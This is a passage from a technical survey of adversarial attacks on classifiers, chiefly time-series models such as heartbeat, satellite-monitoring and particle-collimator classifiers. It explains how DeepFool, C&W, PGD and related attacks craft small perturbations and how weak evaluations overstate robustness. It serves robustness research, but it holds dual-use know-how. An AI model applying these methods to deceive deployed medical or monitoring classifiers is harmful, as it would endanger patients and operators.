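For a network, DeepFool uses the gradient in place of w, moves to where the boundary would be if the score were linear, and repeats from there until the label changes. It then lengthens the whole perturbation by 2% to make sure it crosses the boundary.

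In the earlier example, the margin starts at 0.4 and falls at a rate of 2 for the first 0.1 of movement and at 0.5 after that. DeepFool's first step is 0.4 / 2 = 0.2, which leaves a margin of 0.15. The second is 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.3, for a total of 0.5, which is the true distance in that direction. With more than two classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to the boundary with each other class and moves toward the nearest. For L-infinity, it moves every entry by |f(x)| divided by the L1 norm of the gradient, in the direction that reduces the margin.

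On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 2.3% of the image's L2 norm, against 12% for FGSM. This comparison favours DeepFool because it uses L2, although FGSM limits L-infinity, and gives FGSM the same ε for every image, large enough to fool 90% of them. In a fairer comparison, an optimisation method averaged 2.4% but took over 50 seconds per image, against 1.1 seconds for DeepFool. DeepFool is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation, because each jump is based only on the boundary nearest to the current point.

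Carlini and Wagner's attack (C and W) combines size and success in one quantity:

minimise ‖δ‖ + c · h(x + δ)

Here h is the amount by which the highest competing score exceeds the score of the label the attacker wants, or zero once that label has the highest score. The constant c sets how heavily failure is penalised. For example, suppose an attacker changes a single feature by δ, and h starts at 0.4 and falls by 2 per unit of change. If the perturbation is measured by its squared size, the attacker minimises δ² + c · max(0.4 − 2δ, 0). When c is below 0.2, the best δ equals c, which is too small to reach the boundary. When c is 0.2 or more, the best δ is 0.2, exactly on the boundary. The critical value of c isn't known in advance, so the attack finds it by binary search, raising c after a failure and lowering it after a success.

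On a real network, a very large c makes the search worse, because the first steps then go toward changing the label and not toward keeping the perturbation small. Carlini and Wagner found that 70% of the time, the smallest c that worked gave a perturbation within 5% of the best they could find. When comparing loss functions, they ran 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 steps each, or 200,000 gradient computations per input, compared with one for FGSM. They tried seven versions of h, and the worst gave perturbations about three times as large as the best. The worst was cross-entropy, which is the usual training loss and the one most earlier attacks had used.

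The elastic-net attack of Chen and colleagues adds an L1 penalty:

minimise c · h(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂²

With β = 0, this attack is the L2 version of C and W. After each gradient step on the other two terms, the attack applies soft-thresholding, which sets changes of β or less to zero and shrinks larger ones by β. The L1 projection in PGD uses the same operation but calculates the shrinkage from the budget, whereas here the attacker fixes β in advance. Of the successful perturbations it finds, the attack keeps the one with the smallest L1 norm or the smallest combined penalty.

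In *Evaluating Model Robustness Using Adaptive Sparse L0 Regularization*, Liu, Li and Chen (2024) applied PGD and C&W to a public archive of 128 time-series datasets and added a penalty that approximates the L0 count. The penalty sums δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ²) over all time steps. With σ = 0.01, a change of 0.1 counts as 0.99 and a change of 0.001 as 0.01. However, an ordinary L1 penalty sometimes altered fewer steps. The comparison doesn't show which penalty is better, because the researchers gave every penalty the same weight, 0.00001, although the penalties measure different things.

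### L1 attacks on inputs with a fixed range

Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, usually scaled to 0 and 1, and these limits change the best step under L1. Suppose the input is (0.7, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5), the gradient is again (4, −2, 2, 1) and the L1 budget is 1. The unrestricted step would raise the first entry by 1, but that entry can rise by only 0.3. The clipped step raises the loss by 1.2 and leaves 0.7 of the budget unused.

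Croce and Hein prove that the best step instead changes each entry as far as its range allows, starting with the most sensitive, until the budget runs out. In the example, it raises the first entry by 0.3, lowers the second by 0.4, to zero, and changes the third by the remaining 0.3, for a predicted rise of 2.6. Earlier L1 versions of PGD projected onto the L1 budget and then clipped to the pixel range, which often left part of the budget unused and prevented the attack from reaching some permitted perturbations. The exact projection satisfies both limits at once and takes essentially the same computing time.

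The range of valid input values matters most under L1 because the usual budgets are much larger. On CIFAR-10 they are 12 for L1, 0.5 for L2 and 8/255 for L-infinity. No single pixel value can change by 12, and Croce and Hein calculate that the best step changes more than 24 values on average if the image is random. Their attack, L1-APGD, starts by changing a fifth of all entries at each step and later changes fewer, depending on how many entries the best perturbation so far has changed. A stronger version runs 30% of its steps at three times the budget and 30% at twice the budget, then uses the result as the starting point for a search within the true budget. A set of attacks built around L1-APGD reduced one CIFAR-10 model's L1 robust accuracy to 7.6%, compared with the 59.6% its developers had reported.

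A z-normalised series has no fixed range, so the simple L1 step and plain soft-thresholding are exact again. An attacker can put the whole budget on one reading, which the pixel range rules out for an image at a budget of 12. Changing one entry per step is still slow on a long recording, so moving several at a time early in the search still helps. Attack software written for images may clip inputs to between 0 and 1, which sets every reading below the series' mean to zero and alters the recording before the attack begins. Where a sensor has a known measuring range, the attacker should respect it, but z-normalisation turns that range into different limits for each series. Min-max scaled columns do have a fixed range, so L1 attacks on tables must account for it, as attacks on images do. Attacks that also obey a table's other rules need further constraints.

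### Attacks without the model's gradient

A black-box attacker cannot compute the gradient, but may be able to estimate it from the model's scores by changing one input value at a time. For a series of 10,000 steps, one estimate takes at least 10,000 queries. Random search does not need a gradient estimate. Square Attack, a common random search method for images, tries a random change and keeps it only if the loss rises. If the model returns only labels, an attacker can start from an input that already has the wrong label and move it towards the original while the label stays wrong. Random search and this label-only method also work on decision trees, whose gradients are zero almost everywhere.

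In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute model, perhaps on labels obtained by querying the target, runs a white-box attack on the substitute and submits the result to the target. An attacker who cannot query the target can attack several of their own models at once, hoping that a perturbation that fools all of them will also fool the target. On MNIST digits, Chen and colleagues made elastic-net examples against an undefended network, and nearly 99% of them also fooled a network protected by defensive distillation, which retrains a network on its own softened probabilities. Both networks were trained on the same task, and examples made on a substitute trained on other data may transfer less well.

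Black-box attacks usually find fewer adversarial examples than white-box attacks. At an L1 budget of 12, the most robust CIFAR-10 model in Croce and Hein's 2021 tests kept 71.8% accuracy against the black-box Square Attack with 5,000 queries, but 61.3% against 100 steps of the white-box L1-APGD.

### How weak attacks make models look robust

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) identifies the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss as two reasons why PGD can miss adversarial examples. With a fixed step size, the loss often levels off after a few steps, so running 1,000 steps does not guarantee a strong attack. The paper's variant, Auto-PGD (APGD), begins with steps twice the size of the budget. At set checkpoints, if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss or the best loss has stopped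 improving, APGD halves the step size and restarts from the best point found.

Cross-entropy fails when a model is extremely confident, because its gradient shrinks as the probability of the correct class approaches 1. If the correct class leads by 110 in raw score, the other classes share a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁸, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero, and the gradient becomes zero too. Dividing all the scores by ten would not change any predictions, but the other classes would then share a probability of about 0.00002, and PGD would have a gradient to follow. Rescaling the scores does not affect the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, which divides the gap between the correct class and the highest-scoring other class by the gap between the first- and third-ranked scores. One CIFAR-10 model with 81.3% ordinary accuracy appeared to keep 79.7% under APGD with cross-entropy,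 but the same search with DLR reduced its accuracy to 41.2%.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) uses the term "obfuscated gradients" for this wider problem, in which adversarial examples exist but the gradient doesn't lead to them. A defence can cause it with steps that have no useful derivative, with randomness, or with computations so deep that gradients vanish or explode. The paper examined nine defences presented at a leading machine-learning conference as white-box secure, but without a proof, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Training on FGSM examples can also produce them. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey, cites models trained this way that resisted white-box attacks better than black-box attacks.

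If a black-box attack succeeds more often than white-box attacks, that is a warning sign, since a white-box attacker knows everything a black-box attacker knows. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) treats it as strong evidence of gradient obfuscation. In Croce and Hein's L1 tests, a model with 79.4% accuracy on unperturbed inputs kept between 72.6% and 78.9% against three white-box attacks, while Square Attack, which uses no gradients, cut it to 20.2%. However, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) note in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat five common symptoms as a sufficient test for obfuscation, although some obfuscated models don't show them.

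AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein proposed in 2020, runs four attacks with fixed settings: APGD with cross-entropy, APGD with a targeted DLR loss, a minimum-norm attack called FAB, and Square Attack. An input counts as correctly classified only if all four fail. For all but one of 49 defended image models, AutoAttack measured a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported, and the drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models. Using several different attacks was necessary because, compared with the best of the four, APGD with cross-entropy alone overestimated robust accuracy by 89 points on at least one model, and Square Attack alone by 70.

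Some of these settings do not suit time series and tables. The DLR loss needs at least three classes and its targeted version at least four, so neither is defined for a model that chooses only between "default" and "repay". The difference between the two raw scores is a workable substitute because it does not flatten out when the model is confident. Only Square Attack can be used on a tree ensemble, because the other attacks need gradients.

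*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes AutoAttack as the de facto standard for image models and deals with rounding errors as a remaining source of inflated results. AttackBench, presented in *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), ran 102 attack implementations on nine image networks, allowing each the same number of forward and backward passes. It scores an attack by how close its robust-accuracy curve comes to the best curve that all the attacks together achieve. On CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. Because the score is relative to the best known attacks, an attack could score 100% without finding the smallest possible perturbation.

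Robustness testing outside image research is less strict. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) acknowledges that PGD is substantially stronger than FGSM, but the benchmark it describes still uses FGSM as its main gradient-based test. A model can pass an FGSM test and still fail against PGD, which takes several smaller steps within the same budget.

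## How easily are time-series classifiers fooled?

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues published the first large test in 2019. They trained a residual network (ResNet) on each of 85 datasets from the UCR archive, a public collection of labelled series that includes heartbeats, engine noise and household electricity use. They then attacked the test series with FGSM and BIM, changing each reading by at most 0.1. Accuracy fell on 84 of the 85 datasets, by an average of 43.2% under FGSM and 56.89% under BIM.

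The paper does not state whether these average falls are percentage points or shares of the original accuracy, but they are very probably percentage points. For Beef, a dataset of meat spectrographs with 30 test series, the reported falls of 56.7% and 66.7% equal 17/30 and 20/30. If these were shares of the series that the network originally classified correctly, both figures could occur together only if it had classified all 30 correctly, in which case the two readings would agree.

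Even the drop in accuracy can understate the damage. The attacks pushed each series away from the label the network had given it, whether or not that label was correct, so they could turn a wrong answer into a right one. On Ham, where the network tells Spanish from French dry-cured ham, BIM reduced accuracy from 80% to 21%. Because there are only two classes, an attack that changed every predicted label would have left accuracy at 20%, all from hams the network had originally misclassified. The remaining 21% is therefore mostly corrected mistakes, and hardly any of the originally correct answers survived.

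BIM usually reduced accuracy more than FGSM at the same budget. On FordA, where each series is 500 measurements of engine noise, labelled by whether a fault is present, accuracy fell by 57.9% under FGSM and 70.2% under BIM. When Ismail Fawaz and colleagues raised the budget, BIM brought accuracy almost to zero, but FGSM, which takes a single large step, stopped working well.

### The datasets that resisted

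DiatomSizeReduction was the only dataset on which accuracy did not fall. It is the smallest in the archive, and the overfitted network classified only 30% of its test series correctly before any attack, so the result is not evidence of robustness. In *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability*, Tariq, Le and Woo (2022) trained a ResNet that reached 97% accuracy on the same dataset, which FGSM cut to 10% and PGD to 4%.

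Other datasets held up in the 2019 test. Three of the six hardest to attack came from simulations: CBF, Two_Patterns and synthetic_control. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues suggest that people designed these classes to match human intuition, so changes too small for a person to notice may not alter the classifier's decision. The second hardest was ItalyPowerDemand, in which the network uses electricity demand to tell winter from summer. Its series have 24 steps, the fewest in the archive, and FGSM needed a budget of 0.3 to change the label of a series that the researchers plot. They attribute this resistance to length, since a short series gives the attacker fewer readings to change. A budget of 0.1 per step allows a total deviation of 2.4 and an L2 distance of 0.49 over 24 steps, compared with 50 and 2.2 over the 500 steps of FordA.

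Series length cannot be the whole explanation. Tariq and colleagues attacked three kinds of network on 71 UCR datasets: a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a fully convolutional network (FCN) and a ResNet. Under PGD, the ResNet kept 95% accuracy on synthetic_control but only 2% on TwoLeadECG, although their series are similar in length (60 and 82 steps). The table gives the ResNet's accuracy in percent on the four resistant datasets and on four heartbeat datasets.

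| Dataset | No attack | FGSM | PGD | C and W (L2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBF | 100 | 89 | 87 | 1 |
| synthetic_control | 100 | 95 | 95 | 20 |
| Two_Patterns | 96 | 68 | 42 | 6 |
| ItalyPowerDemand | 97 | 87 | 86 | 7 |
| ECG200 | 88 | 69 | 50 | 13 |
| ECG5000 | 94 | 73 | 61 | 5 |
| ECGFiveDays | 98 | 33 | 4 | 3 |
| TwoLeadECG | 100 | 8 | 2 | 1 |

The C and W attack fooled the classifiers on all four datasets that had resisted the other attacks, and Tariq and colleagues found that it did the most damage overall. But C and W is a minimum-norm attack with no fixed limit on perturbation size, and they do not report how large the changes were. A perturbation that fools the network on synthetic_control may be several times the size of those that FGSM and PGD were allowed. The result therefore shows that a large enough perturbation can fool these classifiers, but not how large it must be or whether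 a perturbation of that size would matter in practice.

Under the C&W attack, the ResNet's accuracy fell from 80% to 22% on Strawberry, from 82% to 20% on Computers and from 76% to 25% on Wine. Each dataset has two classes, and each pair of accuracies adds up to about 100%, as it would if the attack had flipped nearly every prediction. The same pattern appeared on Ham.

The figures for PGD and BIM are identical on every dataset, probably because PGD started from the original series rather than a random point. Random restarts might have found more adversarial examples, so the PGD figures may overstate the networks' robustness.

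### Heartbeat classifiers

Robustness varies widely even among the four heartbeat datasets in the table. The same attack on the same kind of network reduced accuracy to 61% on ECG5000 and to 2% on TwoLeadECG, so a hospital could not use either figure to predict how well its own classifier would perform under attack.

The choice of network also affects robustness, but not consistently. On ECG200, PGD reduced the MLP's accuracy from 84% to 60%, the ResNet's from 88% to 50% and the FCN's from 89% to 16%. On ECGFiveDays, the MLP again had the highest accuracy under PGD, at 46%, while the ResNet and FCN fell to 4% or less. On TwoLeadECG, the MLP kept 44% accuracy, although it had started at only 77%.

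The MLP's accuracy on ECG5000 under C and W looks too high. The attack reduced the FCN to 4% and the ResNet to 5% but left the MLP at 61%, close to its 64% under PGD. An attack without a size limit should be able to change almost any label, so the search probably stopped too early. On Ham, C and W left the MLP at 48%, whereas the much simpler FGSM reduced it to 34%. The MLP may be less sensitive than the convolutional networks, but these figures aren't enough to establish that.

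### Attacks that do not use the target's gradient

Transfer attacks also work on time series. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues altered series to fool the ResNet, then gave them to an FCN. The FCN's accuracy fell by 38.2% with the FGSM versions and 42.8% with the BIM versions. Both networks had trained on the same series, which an outside attacker might not have.

Some classifiers have no gradient at all. A strong older method gives a new series the label of the most similar training series, using dynamic time warping (DTW), a distance that stretches or compresses time to align two series before comparing them. Karim, Majumdar and Darabi (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series*, attacked this nearest-neighbour classifier and an FCN on 42 UCR datasets of sensor and medical signals. Their black-box attack has four steps:

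1. Submit series to the target and record the labels it returns.
2. Train a small convolutional network, the student, to give the same labels.
3. Train a second network, the generator, to alter series so that the student prefers a chosen class, with a penalty on the squared change.
4. Submit the altered series to the target.

The researchers also ran a white-box version of the attack against DTW. They converted the distance to each class's nearest training series into a probability and trained the student on these probabilities. The white-box attack on the FCN needed no student, because the generator could learn from the FCN's own gradient.

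On the FordA dataset, the white-box attack found 796 adversarial examples against the FCN and 247 against DTW, while the black-box attack found 103 and 249. The paper's text contradicts itself on whether the FCN or DTW is more vulnerable to black-box attacks, but its tables show fewer adversarial examples for the FCN on about three quarters of the datasets. White-box access to DTW brought no significant gain over black-box access because both attacks relied on a student model that imitated DTW. The evidence therefore shows that an imitation of DTW is less useful to an attacker than a network's real gradient, but it does not show that DTW is the safer classifier.

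Karim and colleagues report the number of adversarial examples they found, not success rates, so a large dataset can look more vulnerable merely because it has more series. The counts also depend on the target class. On Trace, three of the four attacks produced no adversarial examples for one target class, and the fourth produced one. With a different target class, each attack produced between 1 and 37.

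Their perturbations were also large. An L-infinity budget of 0.1 limits the mean squared change to 0.01, but the white-box examples for the FCN on FordA had a mean squared change of 0.091, the same as if every reading had moved by 0.3. On StarLightCurves, however, the same attack produced 899 adversarial examples with a mean squared change of only 0.002.

Tariq and colleagues used a stand-in network to attack the network that monitored a satellite for the Korea Aerospace Research Institute. The monitoring network predicts the next sensor readings and raises an alarm when the prediction error is too large. In one of the satellite's subsystems, PGD raised this error from 0.020 to 0.748 using the network's own gradients and to 0.382 using the stand-in's. The white-box attacks kept the error above the alarm threshold throughout, so the network classified everything as an anomaly. The network's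 developers reproduced the attacks on the deployed system, which was then offline while they looked for a defence.

Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026) made attacks faster in *GENADA* by training generator networks that produce a perturbation in one pass or in several short steps, without computing the target's gradient for each new series. They tested the attacks against an LSTM (which reads a series step by step), a transformer called PatchTST and a residual convolutional network on three two-class UCR datasets. Budgets ranged from 0.3 to 0.4 per step, three to four times the 2019 budget. The table gives the percentage of predictions that changed.

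| Dataset and target | FGSM | BIM | One-pass generator | Iterative generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerCons, LSTM | 36 | 11 | 19 | 67 |
| PowerCons, PatchTST | 38 | 67 | 66 | 57 |
| PowerCons, convolutional | 38 | 89 | 46 | 74 |
| GunPoint, LSTM | 53 | 82 | 71 | 77 |
| GunPoint, PatchTST | 88 | 97 | 77 | 91 |
| GunPoint, convolutional | 6 | 99 | 87 | 77 |
| Strawberry, LSTM | 82 | 87 | 79 | 76 |
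| Strawberry, PatchTST | 63 | 89 | 95 | 90 |
| Strawberry, convolutional | 23 | 97 | 97 | 53 |

BIM was the strongest attack in six of the nine cases, even though the table shows the best of several generator designs for each case. The generators' advantage is speed. Baronov and colleagues present the problem as black-box, but their main method needs the target's gradients while the generator is being trained. A second version trains the generator on a stored set of BIM perturbations, so it needs the gradients only once, to create that set.

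The table also shows that testing with a single attack can make a model look much more robust than it is. On GunPoint, FGSM changed 6% of the convolutional network's predictions and BIM changed 99% within the same budget. The LSTM on PowerCons would look like the most robust of the nine if tested with BIM alone, which changed only 11% of its predictions, but the weaker FGSM changed 36% and the iterative generator 67%. Because BIM is the iterative version of FGSM, its worse result suggests that the LSTM's gradient is a poor guide to effective perturbations, the problem that obfuscated gradients cause in image models.

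PatchTST, the most modern of these targets, was also vulnerable. However, Baronov and colleagues trained each target on one dataset, so the results do not extend to foundation models, which are pretrained on many series.

### Does the norm make a difference?

Tariq and colleagues compared attacks under all three norms on MSCRED, a network that scores how abnormal a 30-channel series looks at each moment. L-infinity attacks with FGSM and PGD pushed every score above the alarm threshold. The network's F1 score, which falls with both missed anomalies and false alarms, dropped from 0.89 to 0.49. The L2 versions of FGSM and PGD had no effect on the scores. Under L1, FGSM barely changed the scores, but SLIDE, which changes many entries at each step, also pushed every score above the threshold.

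The researchers attribute the pattern to L1 and L2 attacks being harder to optimise. This could explain the difference between the two L1 attacks, since FGSM under L1 puts its whole budget on one entry. But it is a weak explanation for L2, where the best step is as simple to compute as under L-infinity. The budgets are a more likely cause. The researchers don't report them for L1 or L2, but if they reused the L-infinity budget of 0.1, the L2 attacks could change the input far less. Spread evenly over 100 values, an L2 budget of 0.1 shifts each value by only 0.01, a tenth of the shift allowed under L-infinity. In the same study, an L2 attack whose size was not fixed in advance did the most damage to the UCR classifiers.

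None of these studies tests a time-series classifier against an L1 budget. The 2019 test, the GENADA experiments and CERN's collimator study limit the largest change to any reading. Karim and colleagues penalise the squared change, and the UCR comparison by Tariq and colleagues adds only an L2 attack. Liu, Li and Chen used an L1 penalty in 2024 rather than a budget.

A useful comparison would be between the smallest L1, L2 and L-infinity perturbations that change the same classifier's prediction on the same series. The ratio of the L1 and L2 sizes would also show whether the classifier relies on a few time steps or many.

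### A budget taken from sensor noise

*Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* bases its perturbation budget on the noise in the signal instead of using the customary 0.1 per reading. At CERN's Large Hadron Collider, bent crystals steer stray particles into an absorber, but only at precisely the right angle. While a crystal rotates, one monitor measures particle losses near it and another measures them at the absorber. A convolutional network classifies each window of the two signals as correctly aligned ("channeling"), partly aligned or not aligned.

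These signals contain two kinds of noise. The electronics add small, normally distributed errors to each monitor separately, which the researchers model as bounded by some multiple of their standard deviation. Fluctuations in the beam affect both monitors at once. The attacker may therefore shift both signals together by up to 0.10 of each signal's standard deviation, and each one separately by up to a further 0.02. The researchers chose these values from recordings of normal operation as a cautious upper limit on plausible fluctuations.

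The largest possible change to a reading is thus 0.12 standard deviations, slightly more than the 2019 budget would allow on z-normalised series, but the attacker has less freedom. An ordinary L-infinity budget of 0.12 would let one signal rise by 0.12 while the other fell by 0.12, so the two changes could differ by 0.24. Under the collimator budget, they can differ by at most 0.04. This limit matters because correct alignment typically lowers the losses at the crystal and raises them at the absorber, so an attacker trying to imitate or hide it would want to move the signals in opposite directions.

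On 296 test windows, the network was 93.9% accurate without an attack. PGD left the labels of 87.2% of windows unchanged at half the budget, 79.4% at the full budget and 39.2% at twice the budget. Fine-tuning on adversarial examples raised the share of unchanged labels at twice the budget to 57.8%. Replacing the two-part budget with an ordinary L-infinity budget of 0.12 lowered the share from 79.4% to 66.9%.

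These figures don't measure failure rates in normal operation, because the effects of random noise mostly cancel out. The budget keeps each change plausible, but the pattern the changes form together may not be.

The study also exposes a problem with attacks on already z-normalised data. The deployed system normalises each window before classifying it, so the network should only receive windows with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An attack on the normalised values can produce a window with a different mean or standard deviation, which no real signal could produce. For example, adding 0.1 to every normalised reading might change the network's output, but adding 0.1 to every raw reading has no effect because normalisation subtracts it again.

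In the collimator tests, an attack that ignored the normalisation and the zeros that pad short windows appeared to leave only 9.5% of labels unchanged. The figure rose to 76.7% when the researchers converted the perturbed windows back to raw signals and checked them against the two-part budget and the full system. Normalising each series is standard practice in this field, so other tests could have the same flaw. Some of the perturbations from the UCR experiments might stop working if a deployed system normalised the altered series again.

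Operators watch how the predictions change as the crystal turns, so an error in a single window would probably look like a glitch. Neighbouring windows share most of their readings, so an attacker cannot choose a new perturbation for each one. For their proof-of-concept attack on one recording, the researchers therefore optimised a single perturbation against 16 consecutive windows. The predictions moved smoothly from "channeling" to partial alignment and stayed there across the targeted stretch. This error could make an operator miss the right angle and repeat the scan.

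## Can people or detectors see the change in a time series?

People can often see a small-norm perturbation in a plotted time series, although papers on these attacks usually assume they will not notice it. A viewer follows the curve from one reading to the next, but the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms do not depend on the order of the readings. Shuffling a perturbation's entries can therefore turn a slow drift into a jagged line without changing any of the three norms.

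FGSM moves every reading by the full budget ε. Where the gradient's sign alternates from one reading to the next, neighbouring readings shift by 2ε relative to each other, and the plotted line becomes a sawtooth. Where the sign stays the same over several readings, that stretch of the line shifts together, with an abrupt edge at each end. BIM takes smaller steps but also produces a sawtooth, which Pialla, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Time series adversarial attacks*, attribute to its clipping of changes at +ε and −ε.

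An L1 attack that puts its whole budget on the most sensitive reading produces a spike. In *TSFool*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2022) changed one pixel of a photograph and one reading of a heartbeat by 37.72% each. The changed pixel is hard to find, but the spike in the heartbeat is obvious. They call this a toy case, but line plots in general join each reading to its neighbours, so one displaced reading bends the line on both sides.

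### Equal in L2, unequal on the page

Pialla and colleagues measure roughness by how sharply a series bends at each step. Applied to a perturbation δ, their measure is the average over all steps of

(δₜ₋₁ − 2δₜ + δₜ₊₁)²

The expression in brackets is zero wherever three neighbouring values lie on a straight line. The table gives the measure for four perturbations of a 100-step series, each with an L2 norm of 1.

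| Change to a 100-step series | L1 | L-infinity | Roughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step up by 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 | 0 |
| One slow wave, 0.14 high at its crest | 9 | 0.14 | 0.00000016 |
| Steps alternately up and down by 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.16 |
| One step up by 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.06 |

In the alternating sawtooth, each step lowered by 0.1 sits between two steps raised by 0.1, so the bracket is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.4 and its square is 0.16. At the crest of the wave, the neighbouring values are about 0.0003 lower, so the bracket is about −0.0006. The two perturbations have the same L2 norm and nearly the same L1 norm, but the sawtooth is rougher by a factor of a million.

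A change with low roughness can still be easy to see. The spike is probably easier to spot than the sawtooth, yet it has less than half the roughness because it bends the line at only three steps. Visibility also depends on the original series, since a sawtooth stands out on a smooth spectrograph but may disappear in a noisy engine recording.

### Wessell's reader study

*The Evaluation of Distance Metrics for Generating Adversarial Perturbations* (Wessell, 2023), an honours thesis at Emory University, reports the most direct test of what people notice. Six medical professionals with experience of electrocardiograms judged whether plotted heartbeats were natural or computer-generated. Each saw 13 unaltered and 206 adversarial heartbeats, all drawn as plain black lines.

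Wessell made the adversarial heartbeats with the C and W attack, replacing its usual L2 penalty with other distances. One was the Wasserstein distance, which Wessell computes by keeping a running total of each series and adding up the absolute gaps between the totals at each step. Raising one reading by 0.1 and lowering the next by 0.1 separates the totals at a single step, so the distance is 0.1. Raising both by 0.1 leaves the totals 0.2 apart for the rest of the series, so each later step adds another 0.2 to the distance.

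The targets were three networks trained on ECG200 and ECG5000. To compare the distances fairly, Wessell tuned each attack to a success rate of 90% to 95%, except against the MLP on ECG5000, where the rate was 70%.

| Distance used in the attack | Judgements | Share called natural |
|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered heartbeats) | 78 | 51% |
| L2 | 180 | 40% |
| L-infinity | 174 | 43% |
| Wasserstein | 168 | 46% |
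| Four mixtures of L2 and Wasserstein | 714 | 42% to 45% |

The order favours the Wasserstein distance, but none of the differences Wessell tested was statistically significant. Reliably detecting a difference between 40% and 46% would take about 1,100 judgements per distance, by a standard calculation that treats every judgement as independent. That is more than six times as many as the study collected. The readers also did not clearly separate natural from adversarial heartbeats. They called 51% of the natural ones and 43% of the adversarial ones natural, but with so few natural examples, this difference could easily be due to chance.

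The perturbations may still have been visible. One reader told Wessell that physicians have little experience of analysing single heartbeats, and the 51% for unaltered traces suggests that the readers were guessing. They also never saw an original beside its altered version. Wessell recommends showing both, asking how much manipulation the change required, and using recordings of more than one beat. The examples were also unbalanced, so a reader who called everything computer-generated would have been right 94% of the time. Wessell did not include an L1 attack, so the study offers no evidence about spikes.

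On ECG200, the Wasserstein attack changed the series more than the L2 attack did, measured by DTW, on all four networks that Wessell attacked. Yet the readers called slightly more of the Wasserstein examples natural. That difference may be noise, but it fits the idea that a larger change is not always easier to see.

### Should the change be smooth or jagged?

Pialla and colleagues built an attack that avoids the sawtooth. Their Smooth Gradient Method (SGM) searches for a perturbation that changes the network's predicted probabilities but has a small L2 norm and a small sum of absolute differences between the changes at consecutive time steps. They tested it on InceptionTime, an ensemble of convolutional networks, across 128 UCR datasets. SGM fooled the network about as often as BIM and needed a smaller L2 norm on most datasets.

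The same attack succeeded more often without the smoothness penalty on almost every dataset. On the two datasets where the researchers varied the penalty, the attack succeeded less often when the penalty was stronger. They suggest that spikes and sawteeth help to fool the network. This would happen in a network with large weights of opposite sign on neighbouring readings, because the effects of a smooth change would cancel while those of a jagged one would add up.

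The evidence that people overlook SGM's changes is thin because it consists of plots that the researchers inspected themselves. In their main example, a meat spectrograph from the Beef dataset, SGM's perturbation had the largest L2 norm of those compared but was the only one they could not see.

Gu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations*, take almost the opposite view. They regard abrupt shifts in level as the most visible flaw and want a perturbation to oscillate. Their attack, SFAttack, has two main parts:

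- It concentrates on the shapelet, the stretch of the series that best distinguishes one class from the others. Other steps get a perturbation one tenth as strong.
- It splits the perturbation into slow and fast waves with a discrete cosine transform, deletes the slowest quarter of the frequencies, and rescales the rest to restore the L2 norm.

The next table shows how much these definitions of a small change conflict. For the same four perturbations, each with an L2 norm of 1, it gives the value of the extra quantity that each attack limits.

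| Change to a 100-step series | Sum of step-to-step differences (SGM) | L2 norm of the slow waves (SFAttack) | Wasserstein distance (Wessell) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step up by 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 505 |
| One slow wave | 0.6 | 1 | 225 |
| Alternately up and down by 0.1 | 19.8 | 0.05 | 5 |
| One step in the middle up by 1 | 2 | about 0.5 | about 50 |

An attacker who minimises SGM's penalty avoids the sawtooth, but one who minimises either of the other two quantities prefers it. Both groups of researchers describe their choice as harder to see. Gu and colleagues base their claim that slow waves are more visible on research about images, and they didn't test it on people. Which choice is harder to see probably depends on the recording. A heartbeat trace often drifts as the patient breathes, so a slow wave might pass as ordinary drift, while fast oscillation might go unnoticed in a recording that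 is already noisy.

Gu and colleagues tested SFAttack on heartbeats, gestures and speech sounds, with three classifiers for each. Its success rate averaged 83.1%, compared with 81.3% for PGD, and they report that its perturbations were about 17.4% smaller in L2. For InceptionTime on heartbeats, the slow-wave part was 2.41, compared with 5.81 for PGD. The attack deletes slow waves by design, so some reduction was guaranteed. Without the frequency filter, SFAttack succeeded almost as often (82.5% instead of 82.6%), but the slow-wave part rose to 5.39. Replacing the shapelet with a random stretch of the same length raised the L2 size from 13.25 to 15.28, so targeting the shapelet reduced distortion somewhat.

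The paper states an L2 budget of 0.25 but reports L2 perturbation sizes between 4.6 and 15.3 for SFAttack, so the two must be on different scales. This makes the absolute sizes hard to interpret, and only the comparisons between attacks are usable.

### Hiding among the original class

TSFool, the attack by Wang and colleagues, measures concealment against a whole class of series. An adversarial heartbeat may look natural if it lies well inside the range of heartbeats that share its true label, even if it has moved some way from its own original. To express this, they define a "camouflage coefficient":

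(distance to the centre of the true class / average spread of that class) ÷ (distance to the centre of the predicted class / average spread of that class)

Suppose an altered series lies 6 units from the centre of its true class and 8 from the centre of the class the network assigns, and members of both classes lie 5 units from their centres on average. The coefficient is then (6/5) ÷ (8/5) = 0.75. A value above 1 means the series has moved closer to the wrong class, so the network's answer is no longer surprising.

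TSFool attacks recurrent networks, such as the LSTM, as follows:

1. Build a simple automaton that imitates the network but groups series by their visible values.
2. Find series that the automaton classifies correctly and the network does not. These look typical of their class but already fool the network.
3. For each one, find the most similar series of the same class that the network classifies correctly.
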